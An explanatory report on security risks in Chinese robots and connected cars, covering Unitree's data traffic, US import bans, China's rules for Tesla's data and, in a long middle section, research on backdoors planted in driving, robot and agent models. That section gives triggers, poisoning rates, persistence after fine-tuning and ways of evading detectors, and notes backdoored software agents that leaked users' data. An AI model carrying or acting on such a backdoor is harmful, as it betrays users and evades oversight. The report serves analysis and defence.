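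The study describes the robot as a Trojan horse for espionage. According to its abstract, the data the robot sends to outside servers include sound, images and maps of its surroundings. The measured traffic does not support that claim. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server and 27,301 to the second. The larger total averages about 2.5 kilobits per second and could hold roughly two minutes of speech at mobile-call quality, or about a second of high-definition video. The robot therefore cannot have been streaming video or ordinary sound to these servers throughout the recording.

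The study also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second to the main server. At that rate the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes, some 400 times the amount counted, so the figure may be the speed the connection reached in short bursts. In the shorter companion paper, in *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) repeat the rate but concede that their limited inspection did not let them confirm that sound, images or spatial data left the robot. They had seen these data moving between programs inside the G1, as happens in any robot that hears, sees and walks.

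The small total does not fully clear the robot. Two or three status messages would account for less than a tenth of the bytes sent to the main server. The rest may be routine connection traffic, but it could also include a few photographs. The totals also exclude data from the G1's voice assistant, which used a separate connection to a third server. Ten minutes of monitoring cannot show what a robot does when someone sends it a command or when it enters a particular building.

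The location of the servers is less certain than the study suggests when it calls them Chinese. The robot's settings contained one address for China and another, labelled "global", for everywhere else. Unitree had said in March that the servers it used to update robots overseas were not in mainland China.

Alias Robotics sells security software for robots and recommends its own approach as the remedy, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But it also gave the G1's security a B+ and considered it the most elaborate the company had seen in a commercial robot.

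Measured traffic is strong evidence of what happened during the recording, but much weaker evidence that something never happens. Anyone who repeats the recording can check the destinations and count the bytes, so a large unexplained stream would be hard for a maker to deny. A useful test would run for weeks, before and after an update, with the voice assistant and remote control both on and off, and would measure the volume of data on each connection.

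### Telling carelessness from intent

In its statement on the Go1, Unitree said that a backdoor differs from a vulnerability in "concealment and intent", which is a reasonable test. On both counts, CloudSail looks more like an undisclosed convenience than a deliberate backdoor. Anyone who logged in to the robot could read the folder it was in, and the program had an ordinary use. By contrast, Volkswagen's engineers hid their test detection behind a name about engine noise, and the coordinates of rival workshops had no ordinary use in a Polish train.

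A spy agency would normally want a backdoor that only it could use. The Bluetooth flaw was most likely a mistake, because anyone who stood close enough could use it, it was of little use to someone in Beijing, and Unitree did not need it to send updates to its robots. The Go1's tunnel looks more like a deliberate backdoor because it worked across the internet and required a key, but ordinary remote support works the same way.

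A maker's reaction is harder to interpret. Unitree was slow to react in 2023 and stopped answering in 2025. It may have been reluctant to close an opening, but it could equally have been overworked and without a security team. Its better conduct in 2026 is only slight evidence of carelessness rather than intent, because a company that wanted to keep a secret opening would still repair any that became public.

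None of these signs is conclusive, because someone planning a secret opening could make it look like a common programming error. Makris told Axios (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025) that he could not say whether the Go1's service was deliberate or the result of "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, told the outlet it was intentional, but the published findings do not establish that. Proof would probably have to come from inside the company, such as an instruction to a programmer, or from a record of someone using the opening.

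The immediate danger to an owner is much the same whether a flaw comes from negligence or malice. Makris said of the two explanations that "both answers are equally bad". Whoever held the Go1's key could move the robot, watch through its camera and reach other devices on the network. Unitree said outsiders had obtained that key, so they could misuse the tunnel even if the company had built it in good faith. A robot that weighs about 40 kilograms can injure a child if its collision detection fails, whatever the cause.

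The manufacturer's intent matters more when the owner decides whether to buy again. A careless company may improve its products by hiring better engineers and paying researchers who report flaws, but a company acting for a state would have a reason to add a new vulnerability each time researchers close one. A police force can therefore disconnect a vulnerable robot dog without knowing why the flaw is there, but would want to know before buying more. In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches recommends connecting Unitree robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and switching off their Bluetooth.

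### Chinese robots under US law

In July 2026 the United States extended its restrictions on foreign drones to walking robots. The FCC banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, citing national security (CBS News, *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*, 2026). The ban also covers four-legged robots and power inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. It applies to robots from all foreign countries, but Chinese companies have about 85% of the world market for humanoids (AP, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here’s why*, 2026).

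Unlike the drone ban, this one followed a series of detailed public findings about the leading supplier. But the FCC gave broader reasons, citing cybersecurity, other security risks and the danger that the United States would depend on foreign factories. That last concern would apply even to a perfectly secure robot, whether it was made in China or Japan.

The same month, the House of Representatives passed a separate bill that would bar the US military from using Chinese robots, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026). The bill needed the Senate's approval to become law.

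In December 2026, Chinese robots are therefore in much the same position as Chinese drones. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the import ban applied to "new versions", which suggests that companies can still sell models already on the market and that laboratories, universities and police forces can keep the ones they have. These include the G1 robots that Laflamme showed to be vulnerable, whose owners still depend on Unitree's updates to fix them.

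## Behaviour planted in learned driving and robot models

The tunnel in Unitree's Go1 and the workshop coordinates in the Polish trains were in ordinary code that somebody had written, and investigators who obtained the program could eventually read the instructions. In a neural network, millions or billions of numbers, called weights, determine the output, and there are no such instructions to read. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting them slightly until most of the outputs are right.

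Engineers can automatically search ordinary driving code for known types of flaw, because a given mistake, such as copying data without checking its length, looks similar in every program. Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran scanners for such flaws on three open-source driving systems, Autoware, Apollo and openpilot. A file of weights has no comparable patterns to search for, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others, so no single value is suspicious by itself.

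A neural network is a good place for a model backdoor, which leaves normal behaviour intact until a trigger appears in the input. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) distinguishes three places to plant one: the training data, the weights, and the network's structure, meaning the arrangement of its calculations. A firm that labels images for a carmaker can normally tamper only with the data. The carmaker, or a company that sells it a finished network, can tamper with all three. The European Union's risk assessment includes a scenario in which someone alters in-vehicle AI during training.

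### From a stop sign to test vehicles

In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published BadNets, the best-known early demonstration of planted behaviour. They added altered pictures to the training data of a network that recognised road signs. The network still classified ordinary signs correctly, but classified a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed-limit sign.

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested a backdoor on two unmanned research vehicles running off-the-shelf driving software. They assumed that the attacker was a data vendor or labelling company with no control over training. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones arranged in a way they had not found in common driving datasets. With less than 3% of the training data altered, the backdoor worked about 96% of the time on a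 public set of road images. In the physical test, a vehicle crossed its lane and hit a roadside bush.

The crash shows that planted behaviour can survive every step from a real camera to the steering. It is weaker evidence that the same would happen in a production car that checks its cameras against radar or a map.

Later researchers tried less conspicuous triggers. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used mud spots on the road or lens and tested them digitally and physically. Ordinary mud could set off such a backdoor by accident and expose it, which is a drawback for an attacker. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used a pattern in how several nearby vehicles move and tested it in simulation. Such a pattern would leave nothing on the road for an investigator to photograph.

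### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

These experiments leave open whether a sufficiently careful inspector could always find a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some networks can contain backdoors that even such an inspector could not find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

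Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. Honest training produces a classifier *h*, which answers yes or no, while dishonest training produces a different classifier, *h′*, and a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any application *x* into a very similar application *x′* for which *h′* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *h′* from *h*. A test is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, so a backdoor can count as undetectable even if a much slower test would find it.

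The proof has two versions, which differ in what the inspector may see. In the black-box version, the inspector can submit inputs and read the answers but cannot look inside the classifier. This version holds for any classifier if one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and digital signatures depend on them. The dishonest classifier responds to inputs that carry a valid signature, much as a car accepts a signed update. Without the key, an inspector could test for years without finding an input on which the honest and dishonest classifiers differ. Someone who examined the network's structure might still notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

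In the white-box version, the inspector gets every weight and all the training data, and still cannot tell. This conclusion is much stronger, but the proof covers only simple kinds of network. One of them computes

sign( Σ *wᵢ* · cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)) )

where the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random and training sets only the *wᵢ*. The dishonest company follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data, but its "random" numbers contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and newer forms of encryption rely on the same kind of problem. The researchers proved a similar result for another simple network under a different assumption.

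Training a driving network changes nearly all the weights in its many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that kind of training. The theorem also assumes the attacker can make small, exact changes to the input. An attacker can do this with a loan application, which reaches the bank's computer exactly as typed, but a camera image varies with light, distance and dirt, and the proof does not show that the changes would survive this variation.

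"Undetectable" also applies only to the network before anyone has used the backdoor. In the white-box version, the key is a fixed change that works on every input, so someone who saw one altered input could reproduce the effect on others. An investigator with a good recording of an incident would therefore be far better placed to detect the backdoor than an inspector before the sale.

The theorem does rule out a general test that could certify any network from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could instead supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. They concede that this is much harder when the trainer also provides the expertise, as companies that sell driving software usually do. They also suggest adding random noise to each input to drown out the attacker's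 changes, but the buyer would need to know roughly how large those changes were.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a large class of backdoors cannot have this kind of secrecy. If an attacker plants the rule for recognising triggers only through the labels of training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof.

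However, the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and a buyer whose car has never misbehaved has none. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who set the model's weights directly. It should therefore be more useful to a carmaker worried that its labelling contractor tampered with the training data than to a government worried that the carmaker tampered with the model.

### World models in the supply chain

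Some newer driving and robot systems contain a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. A second network, the controller, uses the predictions to choose a movement. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) planted a backdoor in the world model of an open-source driving system by altering 5% of its training sequences. When an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet appeared, the model predicted that the rider would be gone.

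When the rider was visible in all four input frames, the predicted video omitted the rider in 92.5% of cases. In 90.3%, the system planned to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped. Both errors occurred together in 86.2%. Shuai and colleagues had trained the controller on correct driving data and had not tampered with it, and the altered system did about as well as a clean one in ordinary tests. No car moved in the experiment, which used recorded street scenes with the rider edited in, so it could not show whether a separate emergency-braking system would have prevented a collision.

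*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) examined a case closer to international trade, in which a supplier delivers a world model and the buyer trains its own controller inside it, using its own data and goals. The supplier loses all access at delivery, but can still influence what the controller learns by distorting the model's predictions beforehand.

The tests used simulated robots and a trigger in the camera image, usually a red patch. A two-legged walker scored 961 points without the patch and 42 with it. Walkers trained on a clean world model scored 940 in both conditions, so the patch alone did not lower the score. A running robot's score fell from 861 to about 1. The backdoor also worked when the buyer chose a goal the attacker had not planned for. When the buyer trained a walker to run, the patch cut its score from 445 to 40. In the tests where the patch appeared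 only part of the time, normal behaviour returned once it was gone.

The attack was sometimes detectable. Without the trigger, a simulated four-legged robot trained on a poisoned model scored 519 points, compared with 697 for one trained on a clean model. A buyer with a clean model for comparison might have noticed the difference. Riaño and colleagues also compared four poisoned world models with seven clean ones on the kinds of checks a buyer would make. Three of the poisoned models were within the normal range on every measure, and the fourth clearly stood out.

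Although none of these tasks involved driving, the results weaken the case for a compromise in which a domestic company buys a foreign base model and relies on its own later training to make it trustworthy.

### Robot models that keep the backdoor after retraining

Many robot makers download a general vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own task. Fine-tuning on clean data erased much of the effect of earlier backdoors. But Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Inject Once Survive Later* that fine-tuning changes some parts of a network very little, and that a backdoor confined to those parts mostly survives.

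In one set of simulated tasks, the backdoor had an average success rate of 95.3% after clean fine-tuning, compared with 31.7% for an earlier method. In tests on a real robot arm, which used a blue mug as the trigger and three table-top tasks such as knocking over a bottle, the rates were 79.8% and 36.6%.

The 79.8% figure measures how much of the robot's normal performance the trigger destroyed. The clean model completed only 29.3% of the real tasks. The backdoored model completed 28.3% without the mug in view and about 5% with it. The trigger made a poor robot nearly useless, a less dramatic result than the percentage suggests. The effect would also be hard to notice, because an owner used to a robot that fails about seven times in ten would have little reason to connect further failures to the mug.

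A robot that carries out an attacker's plan is more dangerous than one that merely fails. *AttackVLA* (2025) presents a backdoor that makes a robot perform a long sequence of movements the attacker chose in advance. It uses a visual and a written trigger together.

Backdoors also persist in software agents, which use websites and other programs on a person's behalf. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor, which leaked users' data, still worked more than 90% of the time in one test environment and every time in another. Further training that rewarded completed tasks raised the agents' success rate on normal tasks by about ten percentage points but barely weakened the backdoor. This is probably because clean training corrects the errors a model makes on clean examples, and a well-made backdoor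 causes no such errors. The same reasoning applies to vehicles.

Retraining from scratch is more thorough, but a buyer of a large model can rarely afford it. It also fails against a backdoor built into the network's structure. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reset every weight and retrained the network on clean images. Afterwards, a structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while a BadNets-type backdoor worked less than 2% of the time. An inspector can read a network's structure, which is far smaller than its list of weights, but only 37% of the professional reviewers in a related study noticed the added backdoor component.

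Riaño and colleagues tested several repairs that a buyer could make without knowing the trigger. The results below are for a simulated arm that reaches for a target:

| Repair | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Triggered steps close to the attacker's chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 11% | 95% |
| Fine-tune on clean data | 81% | 8% | 39% |
| Remove the least active 10% of units, then fine-tune | 82% | 7% | 39% |
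| Remove the 10% of units most sensitive to disturbance | 80% | 3% | 86% |
| Remove the 80% most sensitive to disturbance | 32% | 16% | 23% |
| Fine-tune to match a briefly retrained copy | 67% | 5% | 27% |

Most of the repairs made the attacker's control less precise, but the arm still failed nearly every time the trigger appeared. In a vehicle, a similar repair could prevent a backdoor from steering it to a chosen place but still let the backdoor stop it. Very aggressive fine-tuning removed the effect in the walking robot, but it also cut the robot's normal score from above 900 to about 650 to 670. With little clean data, it ruined the robot's performance almost completely.

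### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Buyers and developers can also check training data before using it. Boisvert and colleagues ran poisoned examples through four AI filters, some commercial and some open. The best filter caught less than 8% of the poisoned examples in directly altered data. One filter caught 69% in web data where the attacker's written instructions were still visible, but enough poisoned examples remained to plant a backdoor.

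*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) makes such checks harder to interpret. The researchers showed that poisoned data can be nearly harmless alone but become effective when someone adds clean data to the same training set. In one experiment, they trained a small network to read handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the researchers put the patch on new pictures of those four digits, and the network classified 9.8% of them as 7.

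The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch. The error rate on patched digits rose to 60.5%, while the network almost never made the mistake on pictures without a patch.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the first training set, every picture of a 0 to 4 has both the patch and the label 7, so training cannot separate the effect of the patch from that of the digit. The clean pictures show the same digits with their correct labels, so only the patch can explain the 7s, and the network learns to respond to it.

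The effect was larger in a language model with eight billion weights. The researchers instructed a copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 similar lists written without that instruction for other users, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of the test questions that mentioned Michael. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect on its own.

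This is consistent with the evidence on fine-tuning, because the clean examples here were in the same training set rather than added afterwards. None of these experiments showed the effect in a driving network, but driving data would offer plenty of contrast, since most street images lack the trigger. A carmaker could test a contractor's images by training a trial network on them alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by combining them with its own images.

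### How well detectors work

Trigger reconstruction searches a finished network for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same result, since a backdoor may provide such a shortcut. Riaño and colleagues adapted one such detector, DECREE, to their world models. When they gave it the internal state the attacker had aimed for, it separated the models well, with similarity scores of 0.51 to 0.89 for poisoned models and 0.03 to 0.20 for clean ones. Without that state, which a real buyer would not know, a different score ran from 0.66 to 0.95 for poisoned models and from 0.28 to 0.95 for clean ones, so no threshold could reliably tell them apart.

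Other detectors monitor the network while it runs. One, STRIP, mixes each incoming image with several harmless ones and compares the network's responses. The response to a normal image changes with the mixture, whereas a strong trigger keeps producing the same response. Riaño and colleagues scored how well STRIP separated images with triggers from normal ones, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than guessing. When they compared the robot's movements, STRIP scored 1.00 for the red patch but only 0.72 for a faint pattern spread over the image. When they compared the network's internal summary of each image, it scored 1.00 for both.

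The detector's success depended on how they had built the backdoor. When they redesigned the backdoor to evade it, the detector's score fell to 0.49, and the trigger still took control in 96% of the test runs. Comparing movements is also slow, because with eight mixtures the system has to plan nine times at every step. After a correct alarm, a program that sorts photographs can reject the suspicious image, but a car at motorway speed still has to act, so it needs a safe fallback that does not depend on the same network.

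Weight scanning looks for traces that training has left in a model's weights. Boisvert and colleagues tested a method that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's, finds the main directions of change, and flags tasks that produce unusual activity along them. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in one environment and 100% in the other, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an attack. The researchers had set the baseline for normal activity using data that differed from the agents' real tasks. A maker could do better with representative data, but an outside inspector might have to rely on the supplier for it.

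Simpler defences also had little effect on Zhou and colleagues' backdoor. It still worked 87.5% of the time under heavy image compression, 91.5% with added noise, and 90.4% after a fifth of the network's modules were reset.

Tests for detecting planted backdoors have had mixed results. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, designed three robot backdoors that a second signal can suppress. For two of them, a detector of unusual movements caught only 1 to 18% of cases, compared with 96 to 98% for an older attack. A test that compared the overall pattern of movements flagged all three designs on a smaller robot model, but the attacks evaded it on a larger one.

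All these detection rates come from papers that present a new attack. The researchers had a reason to look for a design that defeats existing detectors, and less reason to improve the detectors. The rates therefore show that a capable attacker who knows the detector can often avoid it, but they are a poor guide to how many careless or outdated backdoors a scanner would catch.

### Test vehicles and vehicles on sale

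Among the driving experiments described here, only the lane-detection studies of 2022 and 2024 included physical tests. Those from 2025 and 2026 used simulators or recorded video. Zhou and colleagues tested a real robot, but it was an arm at a table, not a machine moving among people. There is therefore strong evidence that someone can plant a backdoor in a modern network, but little evidence about what it would do in ordinary traffic, and that evidence is some years old.

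These researchers planted the model backdoors they tested, and none reports finding one in a car, bus, drone or robot that a company had sold. The closest to a real-world discovery comes from Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI, which has checked 4.47 million versions of publicly shared models. It flagged about 352,000 problems of various kinds in 51,700 models, including some structures that resemble backdoors. According to Childress and colleagues, no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger these apparent backdoors.

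The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that vehicles on the road are free of planted behaviour. Outsiders have little chance to examine the weights of privately developed driving software, and an ordinary road test would be unlikely to include the trigger.

A better reason for doubt is that a hostile supplier may not need a model backdoor. A single harmful update could stop a whole fleet, while a backdoor requires someone to put a physical trigger in front of each vehicle. The backdoor would be more useful against a particular car or convoy. It would also be more useful after the buyer had blocked updates, because it needs no connection. It would be easier to deny too, since driving software misreads lanes and signs without any sabotage, and one crash would look much like another. Investigators with the recording and the neural network could replay the scene with and without the suspicious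 object. That could show that the object caused the error, but not that anyone intended it to.

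## China's rules for Tesla, and bans on foreign cars near sensitive sites

Chinese officials worry about American cars for much the same reasons that Western officials worry about Chinese ones. In 2021, military sites in China began turning Teslas away because of the cars' cameras. *Smartphones on wheels* (Uznańska, 2025), a report from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, collects what Chinese ministries, standards bodies and city governments have published about connected vehicles. These documents mention sabotage, but most concern what a foreign car could record and where the recordings might go.

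### What a car can reveal

Insurance Journal cites industry estimates that a connected car can collect up to 1.4 terabytes of data an hour. Uploading data at that rate would take a connection of about 3 gigabits per second, far more than a car's mobile-network module can normally provide. The car therefore overwrites most of the data and sends only some of it to the maker's servers.

A record of the car's movements is tiny compared with video. If a car saved the time and its position in 20 bytes every second, an hour's driving would take up 72 kilobytes, less than most photographs. Someone who measured the car's network traffic, as Alias Robotics did with the G1 robot, could rule out a continuous video stream but might easily miss a location log.

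The Standardization Administration of China warned in 2023 that connected cars gather geographic data over wide areas and long periods. It said the data could help someone assess important facilities and study patterns of activity in major military and economic operations. According to Uznańska, Chinese regulators also worry that an analyst could combine data from millions of cars to work out, for example, how much traffic there is around military units or, with facial recognition, where passers-by go.

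Recordings from thousands of cars passing a barracks gate over several months could show who works there, when they arrive and whether more lorries than usual came on a particular night, although one car's recording adds little to satellite photographs. Cameras and microphones inside a car can also record faces and conversations, including an officer's phone call on the way to work, which could reveal more than any picture of the building.

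Chinese law treats much of this recording as surveying. Even outside military zones, images, three-dimensional scans and navigation maps can be state secrets if they are accurate to within ten metres and cover a continuous area of more than 25 square kilometres. A few cars could cover that area, equal to a square five kilometres on each side, in a day. A company that trains driving software on Chinese streets can therefore hardly avoid handling material that the state considers secret.

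The Standardization Administration also wrote that the spread of foreign brands had brought "potential and incalculable security risks". It was arguing for new rules, so it had a reason to stress the danger. Uznańska cites no case in which a foreign carmaker gave such data to its own government.

### Four levels of sensitivity

In August 2023 the city of Shenzhen, where many companies test automated vehicles, published a standard that sorts vehicle data into four levels. The city's standards are not binding, but this one shows what Chinese officials most want to protect:

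| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| S3 (highest) | Maps of sensitive areas, traffic around military zones and government buildings, general traffic volumes, data on more than 100,000 people |
| S2 | Outside recordings with faces and number plates, goods flows, decisions of automated driving systems, the state of the brakes, steering and battery |
| S1 | Vehicle identification numbers, logs of what the driver did |
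| S0 (lowest) | The vehicle's dimensions and technical specifications, weather |

The ranking places state secrets above individual privacy. A count of the cars outside a ministry is in the highest level even though it identifies nobody, while a video of pedestrians' faces is one level lower.

### Storage in China and transfers abroad

China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and Data Security Law of 2021 require carmakers to store key data in China. Carmakers need approval from the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, to send it abroad. Detailed rules for car data took effect on 1 October 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Automotive Data Security (for Trial Implementation)* (2021).

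In February 2026, eight Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on which car data count as "important" and therefore need a security assessment before they leave the country. *China unveils new auto data transfer rules* (Cheng, 2026) reports 27 categories and 51 types of important data. These include images of the car's surroundings, routes, maps for automated driving and control commands, according to *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (DLA Piper, 2026). The guidelines also cover the algorithms and training data of driving software, and the source code of updates that affect safe driving or the battery. Personal data no longer count as important just because they cover more than 100,000 people.

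Under the guidelines, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* (2026), a company that stores data in China but lets someone abroad read them is also transferring them. This definition covers remote access, which Yutong's assurance about its servers in Frankfurt leaves out.

A company that sends car data abroad must keep a complete copy of the outgoing traffic for a week and logs for at least three years. Its systems must also let inspectors analyse the content. Cars themselves may not send data directly abroad, so a tester can identify a violation without reading the data if a car uploads it to a foreign server.

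Storing a Tesla owner's recordings on a server in Shanghai makes them harder for the US and other foreign governments to obtain, but easier for the Chinese government, because China's intelligence law applies to organisations in China regardless of who owns them.

### Teslas at barracks, ministries and airports

Tesla has made cars in Shanghai since 2019. In March 2021, news agencies reported that China had banned the cars from military complexes because of concerns about their cameras. In May, they reported that some government compounds had also banned them. Days later, Tesla announced a data centre in Shanghai that would keep its Chinese cars' data in the country. The company declared it finished in October 2021, according to the Tencent news report *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* (林, 2026).

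The data centre did not end the bans. In June 2022 police in Beidaihe, a seaside district where Communist Party leaders meet in summer, announced that Teslas could not drive there for two months from July. In August 2023 internet users noticed a sign in the car park of Yueyang airport, in Hunan province, that barred Teslas and called the place a "confidential controlled area". Staff said the cars had a mode that films their surroundings after the owner leaves. Tesla drivers could drop off passengers but had to park elsewhere, and the ban covered employees' own Teslas. Changsha, the provincial capital, had no such rule at its airport or southern railway station.

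This unevenness suggests that local officials made their own decisions about an informal restriction. It also explains why the Shanghai data centre did not satisfy them, since it does not stop cars from filming and a guard at a gate cannot tell where the recordings will go.

In April 2024 Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y became the first cars from a non-Chinese company to pass China's official data security tests. They were among 76 models on the first list of compliant cars, according to Xinhua's *China publishes list of intelligent cars compliant with data security requirements* (2024). The carmakers' association and the national computer emergency team began the tests in November 2023. Taking part was voluntary, but Tesla said it wanted its cars admitted to more places. Uznańska writes that the restrictions lasted "until recently", though it is hard to confirm that every local official has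 dropped these informal rules.

### The five certification tests

Tesla's two models passed four tests. In August 2025 the testers added a fifth, and 49 models from 13 carmakers met all the criteria, according to MLex's *FAW Toyota, Volkswagen among automakers meeting China's criteria for data security* (2025).

| Requirement | What the testers check |
|---|---|
| Anonymise outside recordings | The car detects at least 90% of faces and number plates and makes them unrecognisable |
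| Control cabin data | Others receive data from inside the car only with consent, and voice commands processed elsewhere disappear after use |
| Collect no cabin data by default | Collection stays off until the driver switches it on |
| Inform people clearly | The car shows what it collects and why, and lets users view, copy and delete the data |
| Limit the sensors (added in 2025) | Cameras and radar record no more detail, and no larger an area, than the function needs |

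Software that meets the 90% threshold can still leave a person's face visible in a video. If a pedestrian appears in ten frames and the software has a 10% chance of missing the face in each one, the chance that at least one frame shows the face unblurred is about 65%. The real figure would probably differ, because a face that is hard to detect in one frame is often hard to detect in the next. The rules also limit false detections to 10%, so that a maker cannot reach the threshold by blurring almost everything.

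Blurring every face and number plate in a video also leaves the barracks wall, the lorries and the time visible. The storage rules and the new limit on sensors therefore matter more than anonymisation for the military concerns in the Chinese documents.

All five tests concern how a car handles data. None covers hidden functions that could stop the car or disable its brakes, so a car with the date lock from the Polish trains could pass them all. A maker determined to cheat would also be hard to catch, because testers monitor the data leaving the car in a chosen test environment, which the car's software might recognise, as Volkswagen's did. A later update could also change a certified model.

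### Tesla's driving software reaches Chinese cities

The storage rules created a problem for Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system, which the company trains on video from its cars. Tesla's Chinese staff had sought permission to send data abroad since 2021, according to TimesLIVE's *Musk pushes plan for China data to power Tesla's AI ambitions* (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said China would not let the company send the training video abroad and the US government would not let it train in China. Tesla was instead using videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet.

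On 25 February 2025 Tesla sent Chinese owners who had paid for FSD a limited version for city streets. In March it offered other drivers a free month's trial but paused it before it ended. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026) says the launch was suspended pending regulatory approval. Yet Chinese carmakers then only had to register updates to level 2 systems, according to Geopolitechs' *Think Tank Affiliated with Xinhua News Agency*. Regulators could apparently hold back an update even though no published rule required their approval.

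Tesla solved the data problem by moving its AI training to China. In February 2026 its vice-president Tao Lin confirmed that Tesla had built its own AI training centre there, but did not disclose its computing power, according to Gasgoo's *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle*. Tao also said that Tesla's driver assistance data did not leave the country, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The centre is in Shanghai's Lingang area, and Tesla uses officially compliant maps from the Chinese company Baidu, according to *特斯拉上海数据中心“人去楼空”，相关对接团队全部撤离？* (刘, 2026).

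In May 2026 Tesla announced that its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software was available in China, and it later renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving at regulators' request. But the software had not reached drivers by August, when rumours spread that the company had emptied its Shanghai data centre. Tesla denied the rumours and reported them to the police, according to *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China* (Lambert, 2026).

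The upgrade began to reach Teslas in China on 4 December 2026. It can steer through city junctions and roundabouts, and AsiaOne reports that it also responds to pedestrians and cyclists. Previously, Chinese owners could use Tesla's navigation-based assistance only on highways. According to TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026), the upgrade is still a level 2 system and works only in cars with Tesla's newer AI4 computer. On 3 December, Musk said he hoped for broader approval later that month. The launch does not establish that China has granted it.

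Chinese carmakers benefited from the delay. While Tesla waited, BYD and brands that work with Huawei expanded their own city-driving systems. Either worry about foreign cameras or a wish to help Chinese carmakers could explain the government's actions, and the public evidence does not separate the two motives. Some Chinese competitors, including the founder of Xpeng, said they would welcome Tesla's system.

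Keeping the training data in China does not remove the risk of planted behaviour in Tesla's software. Tesla still writes and signs the update, and neither the data rules nor the certification tests check its neural network for such behaviour. These measures protect China against surveillance by the car's cameras much better than they protect drivers against harmful software.

### China's control over updates

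Chinese cybersecurity rules require cars to check that an update is authentic and unaltered. The maker must also monitor and log the update process, particularly failed attempts. Like any signature check, these measures protect against hackers but not against a hostile supplier.

The Chinese authorities can also obtain some of the source code. The February 2026 guidelines refer to code that carmakers file with the market regulator when an update repairs a defect or carries out a recall. This code could help investigators after an incident. To rely on it before an incident, the authorities would have to match it to the program installed in the cars. Britain's inspectors took years to do this for a few Huawei products.

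On 2 July 2026 China's industry ministry went further and issued a national safety standard for all new vehicles with driver assistance. They must support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026). The standard applies to newly approved models from January 2027. Remote management does not necessarily include the ability to stop a moving car, and monitoring has an ordinary safety purpose, since it can reveal a fault that affects thousands of vehicles.

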